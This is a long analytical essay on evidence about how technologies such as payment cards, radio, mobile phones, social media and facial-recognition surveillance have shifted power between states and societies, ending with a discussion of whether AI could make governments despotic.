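Suppose towns with a lot of lightning have 10 percentage points less mobile phone coverage than other towns, because storms damage the equipment, and also have 2% fewer protests. Dividing 2% by 0.10 gives an estimate that full coverage, compared with none, raises protests by about 20%. The estimate is wrong if lightning affects protests in another way, for instance by changing what farmers earn. It is also very unstable if lightning hardly affects coverage, because the divisor is then close to zero.

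### Payment cards in Andhra Pradesh

The best evidence that a technology can raise state capacity comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The state government ran a scheme that promises every rural household 100 days of paid work a year, and it paid pensions to poor people who could not work. Officials stole part of the money, often by recording work for people who had neither worked nor been paid. Under a new system, locally hired bank staff paid people in their own village after checking their identity with a biometric card. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts, home to 19 million people, introduced the system.

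Two years later, only about half of the payments in the chosen subdistricts used the cards. Even so, workers on the jobs scheme received their wages 5.8 to 10 days sooner and spent 22 minutes less collecting each payment. Households earned 24% more from the scheme, although the government spent no more on it. The share of money that went missing fell by 12.7 percentage points (41%) in the jobs scheme and by 2.8 points (47%) in pensions. More people also got work, probably because officials could no longer list invented workers and had to find real people for the jobs.

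These figures cover everyone in the chosen subdistricts, including people whose cards never arrived, so they measure the effect of a government's decision to adopt a technology rather than the effect of everyone using it.

The researchers also tried to separate the effect of the cards from that of the accompanying reorganisation. Payments became faster in every village that switched to the new system, for workers with and without cards, but theft fell only among people who had one. This comparison is weaker than the main experiment, because no lottery decided who received a card within a village. It suggests that much of the improvement came from new staff and from procedures of a kind that the tax department in the bogus-firms case lacked.

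A less capable government might not have managed the smartcard project. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* notes that Andhra Pradesh was ahead of most Indian states in administrative capacity and put a great deal of political effort into the project. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption that capacity is harder to build from a low base. If this pattern holds generally, new administrative technology will help strong states more than weak ones.

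Andhra Pradesh moved up on the corridor graph. It probably did not move left, since the people who lost out were corrupt officials, and more than 90% of users preferred the new system to the old one. But a payments experiment cannot show how a later government might use biometric records of the rural poor.

### Radio and the Nazi vote

German radio in the 1920s and 1930s shows how much a technology's political effect depends on who controls it. Until 1929 the stations broadcast mostly cultural and educational programmes. The Weimar government then introduced political news that favoured the government, and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis took over the stations.

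Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, estimated radio signal strength in each locality from the transmitters' location and power and the terrain. They then compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with good and poor reception. In the September 1930 election, when radio favoured the government, they estimate that it cut the Nazi share from 22.3% to 18.2%. In March 1933, after only five weeks of Nazi broadcasting, they estimate that radio raised the share from 41.0% to 43.9%, an increase equal to about a quarter of the party's gain since the previous November.

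Radio's effect on the vote was modest, but the Nazis and their nationalist allies won just under 52% in March 1933, so without radio they might have missed a majority. They might well have taken full power anyway, because by then they controlled the police and had arrested the Communist leaders.

Radio propaganda also worked after the dictatorship was in place. Where reception was better, ordinary Germans wrote more antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper, and the authorities deported more Jews before 1942, mostly because neighbours had denounced them. These effects were concentrated in places with a long history of antisemitism, which Adena and colleagues measured partly by pogroms during the Black Death. In places without that history, the broadcasts had the opposite effect. How much control radio gave the government over its listeners therefore depended on what they already believed.

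In the terms of the corridor theory, Nazi radio mainly weakened society, by making people less willing to resist and more willing to help the police. It did not make the German state better at taxing or administering, so a researcher who looked only at measures of state capacity would have missed this effect.

### Informers in East Germany and Poland

Surveillance does not need new technology. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, relied on informers, who made up about 1% of the population in the 1980s and reported on their friends, neighbours and colleagues. We include informers here because researchers have measured their effects on society more carefully than those of most surveillance devices.

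The Stasi's district offices each decided how heavily to recruit informers, while the central government decided almost everything else. Neighboring counties on either side of a district border were therefore similar except for the number of informers. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compares such counties after German reunification in 1990. It uses the density of informers in the rest of the district as an instrument, to keep a county's own peculiarities from affecting the result.

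People in East German counties with more Stasi informers trusted strangers less. An increase of one standard deviation in informer density, which is over a third of the average, lowered trust by 0.1 standard deviations. It also worsened a survey measure of cooperative behaviour, based on how readily people return harm for harm, by 0.18. The drop in trust is small for any one person, since it would move someone from the median to about the 46th percentile. The same increase in informers reduced monthly income by 84 euros and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. Lichter and colleagues' 2021 article also reports persistently lower trust. An earlier version, summarised in IZA's *The long shadow of Stasi spying*, estimated that election turnout would have been 1.8 points higher without any spying.

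Stasi surveillance left people less trusting of one another, even after the Stasi was gone. If AI surveillance did similar damage, a country could not fully undo it by changing its government.

A society with little trust can still resist its government. In 1989, after decades under one of the densest informer networks in history, East Germans filled the streets and brought down their government. The informers had probably kept people from resisting earlier, but had not removed the ability to resist.

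Surveillance may also affect some kinds of resistance differently from others. Anselm Hager and Krzysztof Krakowski compared communities in communist Poland with more and fewer secret police officers, using the number of Catholic priests whom the police had corrupted as an instrument. Their original article reported that more officers led to more protest but less sabotage. In a correction, *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (2024), they found that they had left some control variables out of part of the calculation. After they fixed the error, the fall in sabotage was larger and clearer, while the rise in protest was smaller and could have been due to chance. The sample included few communities, so the evidence on protest is weak with or without the correction.

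Either case is hard to apply to machines. Informers damaged trust because anyone's friend might be one. Facial recognition cameras, like those that police use in China, do not rely on people informing on their friends. They might leave trust between neighbours intact but still make it more dangerous for them to meet.

### Printing and the Reformation

The printing press, which Johann Gutenberg invented in Mainz around 1450, is the oldest technology whose effect on society has been carefully estimated. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, asked whether European cities that had a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant after Martin Luther published his complaints against the Church in 1517.

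In a simple comparison, cities with a press were less likely to become Protestant. But printers moved to big cities, which differed from small ones in many other ways. Rubin used distance from Mainz, where printing began to spread, as an instrument for having a press. He also controlled for distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where Luther and the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli preached. On this estimate, having a press made a city 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 43.6 points by 1560 and 28.7 points by 1600. The published article, Rubin (2014), reports an effect of at least 29 points by 1600.

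Printing probably helped spread the Reformation through cheap pamphlets. They usually had about eight pages, preachers could easily hide them, and people who could not read could hear them read aloud. Because transport was expensive, printers tended to reprint a popular pamphlet locally instead of shipping it, so a city with its own press had more pamphlets at lower prices. Among German-speaking cities, 43% of those that printed religious pamphlets before 1530 had become Protestant by 1530, compared with 30% of the others, though a difference this size could be due to chance.

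The effect may not have been so large. When Rubin controls only for a city's population and whether it was a free city of the Holy Roman Empire, the link between presses and Protestantism is positive but could be due to chance. The large estimates come from using distance from Mainz as an instrument, which assumes that distance had no other connection with religion. Rubin's controls for geography make that assumption more plausible but cannot prove it.

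It is also unclear how far the Reformation strengthened society against the state. Printing helped laypeople and junior clergy organise against the Church, which was a powerful institution but also a rival of many rulers. City councils and princes used the Reformation to take over Church property and authority, and in England Henry VIII began a break with Rome that ended in a state church. The Church had also been one of the printers' best early customers, ordering indulgences and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks.

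### Mobile phones in Africa

In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) studied the spread of 2G mobile phones, used for calls and text messages rather than the internet, across Africa from 1998 to 2012. Places with more lightning got coverage more slowly, so they used lightning as an instrument for coverage. Before mobile networks existed, lightning had no connection with protest, which suggests that it affected protest only through phones.

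Mobile phones increased protest only when the economy was doing badly. In Microeconomic Insights' *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei report that when economic growth fell by one standard deviation, or about 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8% to 23% more in places with full coverage than in places with none. The range reflects different ways of counting protests. The effect was strongest in cities, in undemocratic countries and where the state controlled the traditional media.

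Surveys that asked Africans whether they had taken part in protests gave very similar results to the main data, which came from software that searches news reports. This largely rules out the possibility that phones raised the count only by helping journalists hear about protests, while people protested no more than before.

Manacorda and Tesei estimate that about half of the effect of phones on protest came from better information and about half from people finding it easier to act together. Both channels helped people act on grievances they already had. In the terms of the corridor theory, phones raised society's potential all the time, but the increase showed up in protest counts only during recessions.

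### VK and the Russian protests of 2011

Pavel Durov started VK, later Russia's most popular social network, in 2006 and invited fellow students at St Petersburg State University to join. Those students brought in friends and relatives from their home cities. As a result, cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in Durov's years had more VK users by 2011. The number of students a city had sent a few years earlier or later made no difference.

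In December 2011, electoral fraud set off protests across Russia. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) uses the home cities of classmates of Pavel Durov, the founder of the social network VK, as an instrument for VK use in 625 cities. It estimates that 10% more VK users raised the chance of a protest on the first weekend by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. Only about 13% of the cities studied had a protest, so 4.6 points is an increase of about a third. VK use in 2011 did not predict earlier protests, such as those at the end of the Soviet Union, which suggests that cities with more VK users had not always been more prone to protest.

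VK seems to have helped people who were already angry to organise. It did not turn people against the government, which won more votes in cities with more VK users in 2008, 2011 and 2012. VK's effect on protests was larger in big cities, where coordination is harder, and appeared only where enough people used it. Protests were smaller where users were divided between VK and Facebook.

A few weeks before the election, people in cities with more VK users were less likely to say in a survey that they were ready to protest, yet those cities then protested more. The survey was therefore a misleading measure of society's potential power.

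Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) reported in *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* that 58 cities had the wrong coordinates, which had distorted two control variables, the distances to Moscow and St Petersburg. The error mattered because an instrumental-variable estimate is calculated by dividing one estimated effect by another.

| Version | Classmates' effect on protest | Classmates' effect on VK use | Protest effect ÷ VK effect |
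|---|---|---|---|
| Original distances | About 0.06 | 0.132 | About 0.46 |
| Corrected distances | 0.059 | 0.029 | 2.06 |

A result of 0.46 means that 10% more users raise the chance of a protest by about 4.6 percentage points. A result of 2.06 would mean about 20 points, which is hardly believable. Its margin of error is also so wide that it rules nothing out. Durov's classmates still predicted protest but no longer predicted VK use.

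Enikolopov and colleagues argue that this is a technical problem, because the two corrected distances have a correlation of 0.98. They recover the original results when they use only one distance or add random noise to one of them. They prefer to use driving distances, which makes the link between classmates and VK use stronger than in the original article.

Driving distance is a sensible choice because most students travelled by road, but the technical explanation is not entirely convincing. When two controls are nearly identical, their separate effects are usually hard to estimate. Here both effects are precise and have opposite signs. At a given distance from Moscow, a city 100 km closer to St Petersburg had about 8% more VK users. That looks like a real geographic pattern, which could have influenced both where Durov's classmates came from and where VK spread. Adding noise would hide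 this pattern without dealing with it.

A simple comparison of cities, without the instrument, also links VK to protest, but it implies that 10% more users raise the chance of a protest by only about 0.6 percentage points. There is good evidence that VK helped protesters, but much weaker evidence that the effect was as large as the headline figure.

### How governments caught up

The Russian government was not ready for protests organised online. In *Social media and protest participation*, a later book chapter, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) warn that their result may not apply to a government that knows what social media can do. Such a government can censor posts about collective action, as China's does, or flood social media with its own posts. Durov left VK in 2014, saying that he had refused to give the security service data about the organisers of Ukrainian protest groups. Businessmen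 close to the Kremlin took control of the company, so the Russian state did not have to build a rival.

The best evidence on how much censorship offsets the political effects of a new technology comes from a study of 3G mobile internet. Microeconomic Insights reports that Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found in 2021 that the arrival of 3G reduced people's confidence in their governments and made incumbents less likely to win re-election. They used opinion surveys from 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 to compare regions as coverage reached them. Approval of the government fell only where the government did not censor the internet, and it fell further if the government censored newspapers and television.

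This suggests that censorship can cancel the whole effect. But governments choose whether to censor, and countries that do differ from others in many ways that could explain the result. People in censored countries may also be afraid to criticise the government in a survey, so 3G could be changing their opinions without the survey detecting it.

Mistrust of government also does not necessarily make society more powerful. Manacorda, Tesei and Guido Tabellini found that mobile internet increased support for extreme-right parties in Europe. Some parties that gain from mistrust weaken courts and newspapers when they win, so technology that helps voters remove a government can also help install one that is harder to remove.

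Other ways of controlling the internet have had mixed results. *A Comparative Study of Online Disinformation and Offline Protests* (2021) examined 125 countries from 2000 to 2019 and found fewer protests where governments were better able to shut the internet down. Surprisingly, it also found fewer protests where governments monitored social media less. A plausible explanation is that governments monitor social media more closely when people are already protesting. The study cannot determine whether government controls affect protests or respond to them, so its finding on shutdowns is only suggestive too.

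In 2018 Uganda introduced a daily tax on social media use. *Taxing dissent* (2019) estimated that the tax drove some people off Twitter but that protest increased. A clumsy attempt at control can give people a new reason to protest, as the secret police may have done in Poland.

The political scientist Erica Chenoweth has found that mass nonviolent campaigns became more common after 2010 but succeeded much less often than in the 1990s. One explanation is that governments got better at repression. Another is that social media lets people fill a square before they have built organisations that can bargain, call a strike or keep going for a year. Either way, a count of protests would have made society look stronger while its chances of getting what it wanted were falling.

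### Soldiers and factory workers

Some technologies change the balance by changing how much rulers need ordinary people. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Armies became much larger in the nineteenth century because railways could transport and feed them. They shrank in the late twentieth century, when accurate missiles and bombs let states destroy targets from a distance. Onorato and colleagues found little sign that the French Revolution, which historians often credit with creating the mass army, was a turning point in army size.

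A ruler who needs millions of soldiers has to persuade them to fight, and may have to offer something in return. In 1918, after four years of war, Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and to many women over 30. If this is how mass armies affected politics, then railways, which helped make such armies possible, strengthened society far more by making the state depend on its people than by carrying strikers.

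Many countries do not fit this pattern. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union raised some of the largest armies in history and gave their soldiers no say in government. An army also teaches people to obey and gives the state a reason to register every young man. War pushed Prussia towards despotism two centuries before the railway.

Factories may have had a similar effect. The political scientist Sam van Noort collected manufacturing employment figures for about 145 countries since the mid-nineteenth century, and found that countries became more democratic as more of their people worked in manufacturing, even allowing for how rich they were. Workers who share a building can organise more easily than scattered farmers, and a factory strike is expensive for the owner. Because van Noort compares each country with itself over time, lasting national differences such as religion cannot explain the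 result. But countries did not industrialise at random, so something else, such as better schools, could have encouraged both factories and democracy.

The great powers' armies were already shrinking in the late twentieth century, but the average country's score for liberal democracy kept rising until 2012. This fits poorly with the argument that people's power came mainly from being needed as soldiers and workers, since that power should then have declined as armies shrank and manufacturing moved or was automated. Being needed was probably one source of popular power among several, or institutions that people won while they were needed may have survived for some time afterwards.

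Acemoglu and Robinson's model omits this mechanism. Its state and society compete for a fixed income, and neither gains anything from the other's work or military service. A technology that made people less useful to their rulers would therefore not change the capacity of either in the model.

### The effects side by side

The table leaves out the studies of armies and factories because they compare whole countries over long periods and do not use a lottery or similar accident. It gives standard deviations only for the studies of informers and VK, where the researchers report enough to calculate them.

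| Technology | Outcome | Size of effect | Time to appear | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment cards, Andhra Pradesh | Share of jobs-scheme money that went missing | 12.7 points lower (a 41% fall) | Two years | Measured only at two years |
| Radio under the Weimar government | Nazi vote, 1930 | 4.1 points lower | About a year | Reversed in 1933 |
| Radio under the Nazis | Nazi vote, 1933 | 2.9 points higher | Five weeks | Related effects on denunciations before 1942 |
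| Informers, East Germany (no new technology) | Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower for one standard deviation more informers | Measured after 1990 | Yes, after the Stasi had gone |
| Printing press | City became Protestant | 52 points more likely by 1530 | 13 years after Luther's protest, 80 after the invention | Partly, 29 points by 1600 |
| Mobile phones, Africa | Protests per person | 8% to 23% higher when growth falls by 4 points | During the downturn | Only in downturns |
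| VK, Russia | Chance of a protest in a city | 4.6 points, or 0.13 standard deviations, higher for 10% more users | Five years after launch | Measured over one weekend |
| 3G, 116 countries | Approval of the government | Lower | Within ten years | Only where the internet was uncensored |

The two figures in standard deviations are not comparable, though they look similar, because the informer figure follows from a large difference in surveillance and the VK figure from a small difference in use.

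The effects of earlier technologies took between five weeks and 80 years to appear. They appeared quickly when people already had the technology at home and only its use changed, as with German radio in 1933. They appeared slowly when people first had to adopt the technology and then find a purpose for it. In 1460, for example, people could not have predicted from the first printed bibles how pamphlets would later affect the Church.

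### Why local effects need not add up

No study in the table estimates a change in a national index of state capacity, the power of society or civil liberty. Most could not, because they compare places within a country and so leave out anything that affects the whole country at once. Of the work on earlier technologies described above, van Noort's comes closest, because it relates manufacturing employment to how democratic each country was.

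People can also move their activity elsewhere. Suppose two towns each have 10 protests a year. Phones then arrive in one town, activists from the other travel there to protest, and the counts become 12 and 8. Comparing the towns would suggest that phones added four protests, but the total is still 20.

A government's response may also be national. If phones increase protest in the capital and the government responds by arresting activists everywhere, people in areas without phone coverage lose freedom too. Comparing areas with and without coverage would still make phones appear to benefit society, even if the country as a whole had become less free.

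A real local effect can be too small to show up in national measures. Andhra Pradesh had 85 million people at the time, about 7% of India's population. If every Indian state lost the same share of its jobs-program money, and Andhra Pradesh alone cut its losses by 41%, the national loss would fall by only about 3%, too little to show up in any general index of state capacity. Similarly, up to 23% more protests during a recession would hardly move V-Dem's coarse rating of participation in civil society.

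A small effect can sometimes change a whole country. Adena and colleagues added up their local effects and got 2.9 points, which may have been the difference between a majority and none. Their sum assumes that nothing else would have changed without radio, although the Nazis might have put more effort into rallies and posters. Still, it illustrates why the same local effect could matter a great deal in a country near the edge of the corridor and hardly at all in one far from it.

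The effects in the table are probably larger than those of a typical technology. Journals tend to publish clear results, and researchers choose cases where they expect to find an effect, so technologies that changed little are missing. Anyone using the table to estimate AI's effects should therefore expect smaller ones in most places, and should plan for governments to adapt within a few years.

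## The argument that AI makes states despotic

Mobile phones and social media helped protesters first, and governments then learned to censor, monitor or take over the new networks. Some writers expect AI to favour governments from the start, and by so much that society never recovers its position and the country leaves the corridor. Their argument combines four claims:

- AI lowers the cost of watching people and enforcing orders.
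- Governments adopt AI faster than the public adopts defences against it.
- AI reduces a government's need for citizens as officials, soldiers and taxpayers.
- Courts, officials and elections do not make up the difference.

Cheaper surveillance adds to state capacity, but that alone would not make a state despotic. If society grows stronger at the same rate, the country only moves further along the corridor. The other three claims are reasons society might not keep up.

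### Cheaper surveillance

The political scientist James C. Scott used the word "legibility" for how far a government can see and record what its people do. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, which is why they register births and make companies file accounts. Bullock and colleagues argue that AI could make society far more legible. Software could analyse every camera feed live, whereas police now mostly look at recordings after someone reports a crime.

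A government could then enforce its existing laws more strictly and monitor activities it used to ignore. Many laws rely on officers overlooking minor breaches. In 2022, for example, the US road safety regulator recalled a version of Tesla's driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. The software had learned this from human drivers, who often do it and are rarely penalised. Bullock and colleagues worry that perfect enforcement would become oppressive, although they add that it might expose outdated laws and lead legislators to change them.

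The best evidence on whether AI surveillance helps a government control its people comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected 9,267 protests, political demands and threats from news reports between 2014 and 2020. They also found 28,023 contracts between facial-recognition firms and police or other security agencies among nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province bought a system to cover at least 30 million people. At East Germany's rate of about one informer per hundred people, the Stasi would have needed 300,000 informers to cover that population, though informers could also report what people said at home.

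Local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest. When a prefecture (a large administrative area, often a city and its surroundings) had about 18 more unrest events in a quarter, or one standard deviation, its police signed roughly 0.7 more contracts the next quarter, or about 0.2 standard deviations.

It is harder to find out whether the technology then reduced unrest. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but is outside police control. They used a computer to choose the combinations of 18 weather measurements and same-day unrest elsewhere in China that best predicted local unrest. Thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere was one of the most useful. Weather by itself predicted little, probably because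 on most days nobody was planning a protest that it could disrupt.

They then estimated

unrest = β₁A + β₂W + β₃(W × A) + other factors

where W is how far the weather favours unrest and A is how much facial recognition the local police had bought by the previous quarter. The important number is β₃. If it is negative, the same weather leads to less unrest where the police have more of the technology. The table gives the effect of one standard deviation more unrest-prone weather, measured in standard deviations of unrest.

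| Technology | Effect of weather with an average stock | With a stock one standard deviation larger | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 0.92 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Police facial recognition and cameras together | 0.91 | 0.34 | 62% |
| Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies | 0.94 | 0.89 | 5% (could be chance) |

Cameras without facial recognition did not reduce unrest. This suggests that AI removed a bottleneck, since a police force that can buy thousands of cameras cannot pay people to watch them all.

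The result is good evidence that facial recognition helps the police, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The margin of error for the police runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. It also overlaps with the margin for the hospitals and schools, so the comparison between them is weaker than it looks. Unrest was concentrated in a few prefectures, which probably have a large influence on the estimate.

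The estimate also applies only when the weather favours unrest. In average weather, areas where police had one standard deviation more facial recognition had about 0.15 fewer unrest events per quarter, compared with an average of 2.4. That difference nearly disappears after Beraja and colleagues allow for income, population and government revenue. The comparison may understate the benefit to the police, because they buy more facial recognition where they expect trouble. Still, the study does not show a large fall in China's overall level of unrest. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, and claim only that AI provides part of the government's coercive power.

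Rulers often make poor use of information, which is another reason for caution. Suppose a city of 10 million people has 1,000 who would organise a protest, and software classifies each person correctly 99% of the time. It would flag 990 of the organisers and about 100,000 other people, so only one flagged person in a hundred would be an organiser. Police would still have to investigate all of them. The software's training data may also be misleading, because people who fear the police hide their real opinions in public.

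But inaccurate surveillance can still work if people believe it is accurate. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that pervasive monitoring in China makes people regulate their own behaviour and watch one another. They also find that this effect fades as people get used to the surveillance and reconsider how risky it is to disobey. A government that relied on fear of cameras would then have to punish people often enough to maintain that fear.

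### Governments that buy first

Governments can buy AI quickly when they want it. In Beraja and colleagues' Chinese data, most of the extra purchases that followed unrest came within three months. These contracts also strengthened the industry. In the two years after a firm won its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, it produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%, and became three times as likely to start exporting.

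*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, of which Chinese firms made 250 and American firms 215. Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies were buyers in an average of 18 deals each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. The number of deals is therefore a poor guide to which countries are becoming despotic.

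The timing of countries' purchases is more revealing. In autocracies and weak democracies, an increase in unrest of one standard deviation raised the chance of importing Chinese surveillance AI in the same year by 7 to 10 percentage points. Unrest had no such effect on imports of other advanced technologies, or on mature democracies' imports of surveillance AI.

Autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline more between 2005 and 2021. One standard deviation more imports was associated with a fall of about 0.56 on an index where these countries typically differ by about 0.6. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the AI caused this. Such governments also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest, and importing American surveillance AI was associated with a similar, though less certain,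 decline. The most likely explanation is that rulers who have decided to tighten control buy AI as one of many measures.

The study also found that only 1 of the 21 countries that imported more than the median amount during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that imported less. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine.

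Mature democracies that imported Chinese surveillance AI showed no clear decline. This is the closest anyone has come to testing the corridor theory's prediction that the same technology has different effects in different countries. The test is only partial because the prediction compares countries with equally powerful societies but unequally powerful states. Mature democracies differ from autocracies in the power of both their societies and their states, and they may also use the same cameras for different purposes.

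More recent purchases are large. African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* cites a March 2026 study that found at least 11 African governments had together spent more than $2 billion on AI-enabled surveillance for cities. Nigeria spent over $470 million and Mauritius $456 million. That is about $2 for each Nigerian and $360 for each Mauritian, so the two countries' exposure is very different. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) adds that AI is spreading faster than laws to protect people's rights.

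A state can buy an AI system and still use it badly. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. The tax department that failed to act on correct warnings about bogus firms supports their argument. But slow change does not necessarily protect society, because unions, newspapers and courts have to adapt too. The outcome depends on which side adapts faster, and a police force with money, staff and a clear task could easily adapt faster than a volunteer group.

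According to an article in the Journal of Democracy, protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 wore masks, shone lasers at cameras and carried umbrellas to block facial recognition, but police reportedly still used AI to identify and arrest some of them. In Moscow in 2021, police reportedly used the city's facial-recognition network to find people who had attended protests against Vladimir Putin.

These defences are also hard to coordinate. A government can buy surveillance for a whole city in one purchase, while masks protect a crowd only if nearly everyone wears one. If 95 out of 100 protesters hide their faces, the police can identify the other five and question them about their friends. But AI might make hiding easier. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race" in which people use AI to create false identities and financial arrangements too complicated for officials to follow. That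 would help fraudsters as well as dissidents, and could weaken a state without making its citizens freer.

China's Golden Shield, a national police surveillance system, gives some idea of how long a government's advantage lasts. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing to make a complaint, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop them. The second phase added street cameras, which about 660 pilot counties and districts installed in three waves.

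Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, found that pilot counties arrested about 0.1 more political activists per year than other counties in China. The average was only 0.13, so arrests almost doubled. The gap lasted at least four years but had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents or that people may have learned to hide, but has no data to distinguish the two explanations. The first would mean that the state had suppressed dissent, while the second would mean that society was adapting.

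### Governments that need their people less

The claim about dependence is the most ambitious part of the argument and has the least evidence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments serve their people partly because voters can remove them and partly because governments cannot function without people's cooperation. They think the second reason may be more important but is easy to overlook because no government has ever done without its people.

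They describe how AI could weaken this dependence:

- **Taxes.** Governments invest in schools and health partly because productive workers pay taxes. If AI did most of the work, governments could raise most of their money from the profits of AI instead.
- **Force.** Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a ruler cannot mistreat the families and communities they come from too badly. Automated surveillance and weapons would need far fewer people.
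- **Administration and law.** Officials and judges use their own judgement when they apply rules. A ruler may prefer software that doesn't take bribes, build up its own following or object on grounds of conscience.

Refusals to obey orders have decided whether governments survived. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the police and troops it had assembled held back. A month later the Berlin Wall was open. Machines that obeyed every order would not have held back if ordered to act, although commanders would still have had to give the order.

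China provides a little evidence that this has begun. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired significantly fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This saves money and means that a ruler needs the loyalty of fewer people. But a strike or a leak by a few of the people who run the software could do more damage.

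Xu's theory adds a reason why governments might spend less on their people. Dictators often do not know who their committed opponents are, so they provide public services to keep everyone else content. Imagine a county with 1,000 discontented people, 20 of whom would organise a protest, where welfare costs 1 unit per person and an arrest costs 10. If the police cannot identify the organisers, they would have to arrest all 1,000 people at a cost of 10,000, while welfare for everyone would cost 1,000. If surveillance narrows the suspects to 50, arrests cost only 500. The government would switch from welfare to arrests once it had fewer than 100 suspects.

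Xu found what the theory predicts. After the first phase of the Golden Shield, police spending rose 3.6% to 11.6% more in counties that had completed the system than in other counties, while spending on welfare and agriculture rose less. In the camera counties, the number of hospital beds and some agricultural output were 2.4% to 12% lower than they would otherwise have been. These shortfalls were mostly slower increases, not cuts.

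The spending results are weaker evidence than the arrest results. Xu counted a prefecture as having finished the first phase early if the ministry gave it an award in 2006, but police forces that win awards may have had more ambitious leaders and growing budgets even without the surveillance system. A county that had to pay for the system would have had less money for welfare, even if its leaders still wanted to keep people happy. Most of the data also come from before the police had AI. The results are relevant to AI because they show how a government with better information might behave, but they don't measure AI's effect.

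Governments that do not need their people's taxes are usually compared to states that live on oil. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states tend to be less responsive to citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI models, makes the same comparison and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens. A better illustration of the argument is that oil money has allowed their rulers to avoid elections with real power.

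Norway found oil in 1969 and remained one of the world's most democratic countries. It already had strong unions, parties and courts, which decided how to use the money. This suggests that a new source of income does most harm where society is already weak, as the corridor theory would predict. A tax on AI might pay for services after people lose their jobs, but it would not restore their bargaining power, because the government's income would then come from AI companies. *Position* argues for passing the tax before governments lose the incentive to.

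People's economic importance has not yet fallen much. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century. Even if people's economic importance falls, they may keep their political power for some time, as they did after armies shrank. But if institutions decay slowly after people lose their bargaining power, workers' stable share of income today gives little reassurance about the future.

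A government that no longer needed its people might still treat them well. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that automated government could bring less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. People might then be content and have most of their civil liberties, but society would have lost the ability to insist on them. A measure of civil liberty would not show this loss until a ruler chose to take those liberties away.

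### Courts, officials and elections

The research on democratic breakdown suggested that impartial officials can protect people from their own government. Replacing those officials with software might remove that protection.

Public administration researchers use the term "artificial discretion" for judgements that officials once made and software now makes or guides. By 2023 the US government had listed over 1,000 uses of AI, and Bullock and colleagues found that most processed information or supported decisions, while people remained responsible for the complicated decisions. They expect more capable AI to take over whole roles. One system run by a few people might then replace thousands of officials who each decide cases, a centralisation of control that Bullock and colleagues consider incompatible with free societies.

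Human discretion also harms people. The US tax agency audits people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, at a high rate, which disproportionately affects Black single mothers. Bullock and colleagues blame this partly on old software that can only handle simple tax returns, and think that better AI could consider people's circumstances and examine the complicated returns of the rich. The payment cards in Andhra Pradesh also took power away from local officials, and poor villagers benefited. So automating officials' decisions increases freedom in some cases and reduces it in others, depending mainly on whether anyone outside the government can find out what the software does and get a decision reversed.

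A Dutch case shows how badly automated decisions can go wrong and how institutions can respond. The tax authority used risk scores that counted foreign nationality against people claiming childcare benefits, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Journalists, members of parliament and an official inquiry exposed this, and the government resigned in January 2021. The checks worked, but only after families had spent years losing their savings, homes and sometimes custody of their children.

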